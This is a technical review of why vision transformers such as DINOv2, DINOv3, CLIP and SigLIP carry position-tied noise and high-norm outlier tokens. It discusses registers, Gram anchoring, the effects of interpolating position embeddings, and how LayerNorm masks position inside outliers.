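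Researchers also disagree about whether position is harmful within a single image. Cuttano and colleagues deliberately keep it when they group the patches of one image, whereas Lin and colleagues get much better groups by suppressing it. This is probably because their grouping methods differ. Cuttano and colleagues start from single patches and merge similar ones step by step. A smooth positional wave barely changes from one patch to the next, so it does little harm and may help to keep regions connected. Lin and colleagues use TokenCut, which divides the whole image in two, and a wave across the image can easily make it separate one side from the other. They show failures of this kind, in which the predicted box runs along two borders of the image.

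### What Gram anchoring does

DINOv3's Gram anchoring stabilises the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of patch features in an image. It therefore addresses a third problem: patch similarities that drift as training continues. It isn't a substitute for registers, and there is no reason to expect it to remove position-tied noise. If each feature is the sum of a content part $\mathbf{c}_i$ and a positional part $\mathbf{p}_i$, an entry of the matrix is

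$$\mathbf{f}_i^\top\mathbf{f}_j = \mathbf{c}_i^\top\mathbf{c}_j + \mathbf{c}_i^\top\mathbf{p}_j + \mathbf{p}_i^\top\mathbf{c}_j + \mathbf{p}_i^\top\mathbf{p}_j$$

The last term is the same for every image. If the network already has a positional pattern when anchoring begins, keeping the matrix stable helps preserve that pattern.

Cuttano and colleagues suspect that Gram anchoring amplifies the pattern, but measurements by Lin and colleagues suggest that it isn't the main cause. They measured iBOT, which adds masked-patch prediction to DINO's training and otherwise uses the same data and architecture. Its $\kappa$ was 0.68 in the last layer, without Gram anchoring or a rotary embedding. DINOv2, which also has neither, reached 0.76. Gram anchoring, the rotary embedding and DINOv3's other changes could together explain the rise from 0.76 to DINOv3's 0.95, but not most of the pattern.

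Lin and colleagues then isolated the patch-level objective by training two small models from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes. Both used the same data order, schedule and random seed, but only one was trained to predict masked patches. That model developed a strong positional pattern in its last layer within 10 epochs, while the other model's pattern stayed far weaker for all 100 epochs. In a second experiment, they continued training the released iBOT-small for 20,000 steps, with and without the patch objective. Dropping the objective weakened the pattern within the first half of the run, while keeping it preserved the pattern.

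The pattern formed in the early and middle layers of every model family traced, including DINO, where it faded only towards the end. This may be why position remains readable in DINO. It also helps to explain why registers are poorly suited to removing this noise. Registers give the network a place for global information, but they don't change the training objective for the patch tokens, and a network can predict a hidden patch more easily if it keeps track of the patch's position. The experiments with matched training used only small models, so the strength of the effect in larger ones is less certain.

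### The answer by model size and embedding type

In DINOv2 models with learned position embeddings, registers don't reliably remove position-tied noise. The base model has no outliers for registers to remove, and weak artifacts remain with them. A user who trains a linear layer on the features should expect these artifacts to reduce mIoU by about a point at most. In the Large model, registers remove outliers and greatly improve object discovery, but a probe can still read position from the features as well as before. The probe doesn't measure whether the position signal does less harm. The argument for the giant model is based on how registers work. They don't alter the position embeddings, so they offer no obvious way to remove a pattern that comes from those embeddings.

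The evidence is clearer for models with rotary embeddings, and comes mainly from DINOv3. Its small, base and large models all have registers, yet all show a positional bias strong enough to disrupt matching and object discovery. Both groups tested DINOv3 only as released, so their results don't show whether the bias would be stronger without registers. EVA-02, the other rotary model with visible artifacts, adds little evidence because its noise may come from CLIP.

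CLIP-type models are a partial exception, even though they use learned position embeddings. Their features depend only weakly on position, and Chen and colleagues found that position embeddings alone couldn't account for the artifacts. Registers may remove a larger share of the visible defects in these models because less of the damage is positional.

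## How do the two mechanisms affect each other inside the network?

Position-tied noise and high-norm outliers share the residual stream, so each could affect the other. Good evidence shows that position influences where outliers appear. Outliers may also affect position information, both in their own tokens and in the patches that attend to them, but the support for this comes mostly from the network's equations, and few experiments have measured it.

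### Stripes in the outlier map

In the official DINOv2 model, a map of how often each grid position holds an outlier has vertical stripes. Image content can't explain the stripes, because photographs don't show sky or walls in the same narrow columns every time.

Darcet and colleagues traced the stripes to a detail of the training code. DINOv2 stores its position embeddings as a 16 × 16 table, but training also requires a 7 × 7 version, presumably for small crops. The code shrank the table by bicubic interpolation without antialiasing, which makes each new embedding a weighted sum of a 4 × 4 block of old ones. The sampling points lie 16/7 ≈ 2.3 cells apart, so some old embeddings are close to a sampling point and others fall between two.

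Training sends gradients back through the same weights. If every new embedding receives a gradient of 1, each old embedding receives the sum of its weights. For PyTorch's bicubic kernel, one can work out these sums along one axis:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 0.34 | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.57 |

Columns 9 to 16 mirror these values. Training on the small grid therefore updates column 4 at almost full strength and column 5 weakly in the opposite direction. Antialiasing spreads each sampling point over more cells, so every sum away from the edges is close to 7/16, or 0.44.

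Darcet and colleagues sent unit gradients through the two-dimensional interpolation and got stripes similar to those in the outlier map. When they trained their own models with antialiasing, the stripes disappeared but the outliers remained, so the interpolation seems to affect where outliers appear but not whether they do. They also used different training data from the official model, but that is unlikely to have removed the stripes. Bicubic interpolation treats rows and columns alike, so the gradients alone should produce a lattice. Something else, still unexplained, must favour the vertical direction.

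### How position could decide between similar patches

Darcet and colleagues did not test how an uneven position table leads to outliers in certain columns. Register neurons, the MLP neurons that create outliers, offer a possible route. Suppose a patch token consists of a content part $\mathbf{c}^i$ and a position part $\mathbf{p}^i$. The activation of a register neuron on that patch is

$$a^i = \phi\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c}^i + \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p}^i}{\sigma^i} + b\right)$$

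where $\sigma^i$ is the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides the token, $\phi$ is the nonlinearity, $b$ is a constant, and $\mathbf{w}$ combines the neuron's input weights with the rest of the normalisation. The term $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{p}^i$ gives each grid cell an offset that is the same for every image. In a clear sky, where dozens of patches have nearly the same content, small differences in this offset could decide which patches become outliers.

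This would also explain why outliers in CLIP often jump when Ro and colleagues shift the crop by one patch. Each patch of sky keeps its content but moves to a cell with a different offset, although the change in its surroundings could also cause the jump.

Register neurons respond at every outlier in an image, so Jiang and colleagues concluded that the neurons are not position-specific. This response pattern rules out a separate neuron for each region of the grid, but a neuron may still respond more readily in some columns than in others.

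Outliers can form without an added position embedding. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a version of its 7-billion-parameter model trained for 150,000 iterations with no measure against outliers. High-norm patches appeared in the sky and other background areas, although DINOv3 encodes position by rotation inside attention.

### Borders and backgrounds

Outliers are also more common near the border of the grid than in the centre. Darcet and colleagues attribute this to the way people take photographs: the subject is usually in the middle, so the border mostly shows background. The explanation is plausible, but counting outliers per cell can't confirm it. If $u$ describes what a patch shows, the outlier rate at position $i$ is

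$$\Pr(\text{outlier}\mid i) = \sum_u \Pr(\text{outlier}\mid u, i)\,\Pr(u\mid i)$$

The second factor, how often each kind of content appears at that position, differs between border and centre. The first factor, how likely a patch with given content is to become an outlier there, may differ too. Either factor or both could explain why outliers are more common at the border. Only the first can explain the stripes, because the content of photographs has no such stripes.

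The training photographs could even create a real position effect. If border patches usually show background, the network may learn to treat a border position as a sign that a patch is redundant. It might then tend to place outlier tokens at the border even when an image's background is in the middle.

### Position embeddings that are outliers themselves

In one network, the same tokens have both defects. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, trained a model to control a simulated household robot. The model uses SigLIP, an image encoder trained on images and text, and passes the patch tokens to a language model. To understand the robot's failures, they plotted how strongly the tokens for its planned movements attended to each patch of three camera images. The same few patch positions received high attention in all three cameras and in every frame,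 and the average maps of different episodes had a correlation of 0.97.

The cause was the position embeddings. A few had extremely high norms, including one of 313 when the mean was 22, and most of that length was in a single channel. The 12 cells with the most attention received 31.9% of all attention to the images, compared with less than 5% if attention were spread equally over the grid's 256 cells.

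Larchenko and colleagues treat this as the same artifact that Darcet and colleagues described, but its origin is different. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, MLP neurons write the large vector partway through the network, and its location depends on the image. In this SigLIP model, the position embedding supplies the large vector before the first layer, so it is always in the same cells.

Adding registers alone did not solve the problem. Larchenko and colleagues added eight to the already trained image encoder, but early in further training, the registers had barely changed and the outlier cells were the same as before. They then edited the model directly, copying the position embeddings of the most attended cells into the registers and replacing each original with the average of its neighbours. The training loss rose but recovered within a few hundred steps, after which the attention maps followed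 objects and the robot's grippers.

This suggests that newly added registers don't readily replace an outlier built into a position embedding. The evidence is limited, because Larchenko and colleagues also added other tokens and attention sinks to the model and did not test the changes separately. Their before-and-after maps also show different tasks. The result doesn't conflict with the success of registers in DINOv2, where the network had them from the start of training.

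### What happens to position inside an outlier

Position can influence where an outlier forms, but the outlier then makes that position harder for later layers to use. This follows from LayerNorm. Write an outlier token as

$$\mathbf{z}^i = \mathbf{c}^i + \mathbf{p}^i + \mathbf{s}$$

where $\mathbf{s}$ is the large vector that all outliers share. If $\mathbf{C}$ is the matrix that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, and $D$ is the number of entries, LayerNorm computes

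$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{z}^i) = \boldsymbol{\gamma}\odot\sqrt{D}\,\frac{\mathbf{C}(\mathbf{c}^i + \mathbf{p}^i + \mathbf{s})}{\lVert\mathbf{C}\mathbf{z}^i\rVert} + \boldsymbol{\beta}$$

with learned scale $\boldsymbol{\gamma}$ and shift $\boldsymbol{\beta}$, and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry. Before the learned scale, every token has length $\sqrt{D}$, and the position part contributes a share of $\lVert\mathbf{C}\mathbf{p}^i\rVert / \lVert\mathbf{C}\mathbf{z}^i\rVert$ of it.

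Suppose the position part has length 5 and the subtracted mean is negligible. The position part is then 10% as long as a normal token of norm 50, but only 1% as long as an outlier of norm 500. With $D = 1536$, as in DINOv2-giant, every normalised token has a length of about 39, so the position part has length 3.9 in the normal token and 0.39 in the outlier. With the average norms that Wang and colleagues measured in that model, the position part is about 7.5 times shorter in outliers than in normal tokens.

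Queries, keys and values all come from the normalised token. The position part of a normal patch's query can direct its attention to neighbouring patches. An outlier's query is almost the same wherever the outlier is in the image, so the weights it gives to other tokens depend mainly on their keys. This could help explain how outliers collect information from the whole image.

The behavior of registers fits this explanation. Darcet and colleagues averaged the last-layer attention maps of a DINOv2 model with registers over a random set of ImageNet-22k images. The registers and the [CLS] token attended to broad areas, while an ordinary patch attended to a much narrower area. But registers never had a patch position to lose, so averaging the attention maps of outlier patches in the same way would be a better test.

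LayerNorm shrinks the content part by the same factor, so it can't alone explain why outliers reveal the image class well but their own position poorly. The updates from later blocks may explain the rest. Each block works on normalised tokens, so its updates don't have to shrink when the token gets longer. Global information added after the outlier forms can therefore accumulate at full size, while the position part stays at length 5. PVT-b2 doesn't fit this account, since Baxevanakis and colleagues found that its longest tokens reveal their position best.

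### Masked or erased

The information in the derivation is masked, meaning that it is still in the residual stream but is too small after normalisation for later blocks to make much use of it. It is erased only if a block writes a vector that cancels it. Unlike erased information, masked information can return if a later layer cancels $\mathbf{s}$. In the example, the position part would then make up 10% of the token again.

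Jiang and colleagues' experiment with misleading text is relevant to this distinction. They used RTA-100, a set of about 1,000 photographs of objects from 100 classes, each with a misleading word written over the object. They used a text detector to find the largest area of text in each image, then moved CLIP's outliers onto the patches there by editing about 0.02% of the network's neurons.

The edit blocked the attack about as well as filling the text area with its average colour, which changed about 10% of the input. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the information in an outlier's patch is lost from the computation rather than moved to other tokens. The near-identical results support this. If much of the word's meaning had reached other patches before the outliers formed, the attack should have succeeded more often after the edit than with the text covered.

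However, the experiment can't distinguish masking from erasure, because in either case the [CLS] token would receive too little of the word to change the label. It also tested only the patch's content, not its position. LayerNorm treats the content and position parts of a token alike, so the position part should be masked as well, but that is an inference from the equation.

Direct evidence from inside outlier tokens is weak. The texture features that Varma and colleagues found would suggest some local content survives, but they come from a model without distinct outliers. In DINOv2-giant, probes can still recover some position information from outliers, so this information is probably not completely erased.

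### When a shared bias becomes positional

Outliers could also add to the noise in other patches, because each patch that attends to them receives part of their value vectors. If all outliers have roughly the same value $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$, and $\alpha_i^k$ is the attention that patch $k$ pays to outlier $i$, then patch $k$ receives

$$\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\alpha_i^k\mathbf{v}_i \approx S^k\bar{\mathbf{v}}, \qquad S^k = \sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}}\alpha_i^k$$

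where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of outliers. If $S^k$ is the same for every patch, all patches receive the same vector, and no pattern appears in the feature map. This shared bias is not position-tied noise.

If patches in some cells consistently pay more attention to the outliers, the result is different. Let $\bar S^k$ be the average of $S^k$ over many images, and $\bar S$ its average over the whole grid. The term

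$$(\bar S^k - \bar S)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

is then a position-tied pattern, and it points in the same direction everywhere. For example, if corner patches give outliers 60% of their attention, central patches give them 40%, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ has length 10, one attention layer pushes corner and centre 2 units apart. If $S^k$ depends only on what a patch shows, its average can still vary over the grid because photographs have common layouts, but the pattern would move with the content.

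In the equations, $S^k$ can depend on position because the query of patch $k$ contains its position part. The dependence disappears only if the learned weights make that part irrelevant to the outlier's key. Replacing outliers with a fixed extra key and value in each attention head would not prevent this dependence, since the queries would still vary with position.

For language models, Sun and colleagues found that this contribution was nearly identical for all tokens. No comparable measurement seems to exist for the patches of a vision transformer. Jiang and colleagues compared what different numbers of registers contribute to other tokens in DINOv2, but not how the contribution varies by position. They also used cosine similarity, which ignores length, the only thing a change in $S^k$ affects in the equation above.

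The effect will be small if the outliers have short value vectors. This may be true in OpenCLIP, whose outliers are not visible in maps of the values. Darcet and colleagues suspect that the layer that computes the values maps these outliers to almost zero because they lie in its null space. If they are right, OpenCLIP's outliers receive attention but add very little to other patches.

*VisiPruner* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models that take images as input, where the image tokens that attract the most attention have unusually small values. When the researchers removed these tokens in one example, sinks in the text gained 0.051 of the attention weight, about 95% of the 0.053 that the removed tokens had received. Apparently this attention had to go somewhere, and it mattered little which tokens received it. If vision transformers work in the same way, $S^k$ depends more on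 the attending patch than on which outliers are available.

The attention maps of the registers show which areas each register reads from, not which patches receive its output. In the model that Darcet and colleagues examined, register 3 attended more to the border, the others more to the centre, and register 2 slightly more to the upper part of the image. The border focus may also reflect content, because most ImageNet-22k images have an object in the middle and background around it.

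A built-in constant may not always be enough to prevent outliers. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, *DINOv3* reports that four registers eliminated the high-norm patches, while attention biases left some. Registers may provide something that a constant does not, or this form of bias may have been harder to train.

### Both components across the layers

Position information is already strong when outliers form. Lin and colleagues measured their index $\kappa$, the share of a model's response to white noise that recurs from one noise image to the next, in the keys of every layer. They averaged it separately for models trained with and without a loss on individual patches. Both averages reached about 0.72 a third of the way through the network and stayed close until a relative depth of 0.42. Outliers appear at layer 15 of 40 in DINOv2-giant and layer 17 of 24 in DINOv2-large. A strong position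 signal is therefore available to register neurons when they select patches, although these measurements don't show that the neurons use it.

The later changes in position information don't seem to depend on outliers among the patches. They also occur in models with registers. The position signal shrinks into fewer dimensions in the DINOv2-base model that Fel and colleagues studied, and the bias grows in the DINOv3 model used in *AutoRASOR*.

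Registers do seem to affect the recurring pattern, however. Lin and colleagues measured $\kappa$ in the last-layer keys of four sizes of DINOv2, with and without registers, and ran the object discovery method TokenCut on three of those sizes. The table gives each result as without / with registers.

| DINOv2 size | $\kappa$ | VOC 2007 object discovery (CorLoc) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.75 / 0.54 | 40.7 / 43.3 |
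| Base | 0.75 / 0.58 | 47.7 / 49.0 |
| Large | 0.78 / 0.56 | 46.4 / 58.9 |
| Giant | 0.65 / 0.48 | – |

$\kappa$ is lower with registers at every model size, but about half of the response still recurs. In the large and giant models, part of the drop could come from outliers. White noise makes all patches similarly uninformative, so outliers may fall on the cells with the highest position offset each time and raise $\kappa$ as part of the recurring pattern. Registers would then lower $\kappa$ by removing these outliers, even if the position signal in the other patches stayed the same.

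The small and base models show a similar drop, although neither has high-norm outliers in its output. Baxevanakis and colleagues found keys with unusually high norms in DINOv2-small, which might play the same role. The models with registers also come from separate training runs and, at the smaller sizes, probably learned from a different teacher.

Test-time registers help separate these possibilities because they move the outliers without changing the weights. In DINOv2-large, adding one raised the TokenCut score from 46.4 to only 49.2, while the version trained with registers scored 58.9. Moving the outliers therefore accounts for 2.8 of the 12.5 points. With LOST, a test-time register achieved most of the gain from trained registers. This may be because TokenCut compares only the directions of the keys, while LOST uses raw dot products, which very long keys distort more.

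A weaker position pattern could account for some of the remaining 9.7 points. But it can't explain them all on its own, because a similar drop in $\kappa$ came with gains of only 2.6 points in the small model and 1.3 in the base model. Training with registers may change the large model's patch features in other ways, or the benefit of a weaker pattern may depend on also removing the outliers.
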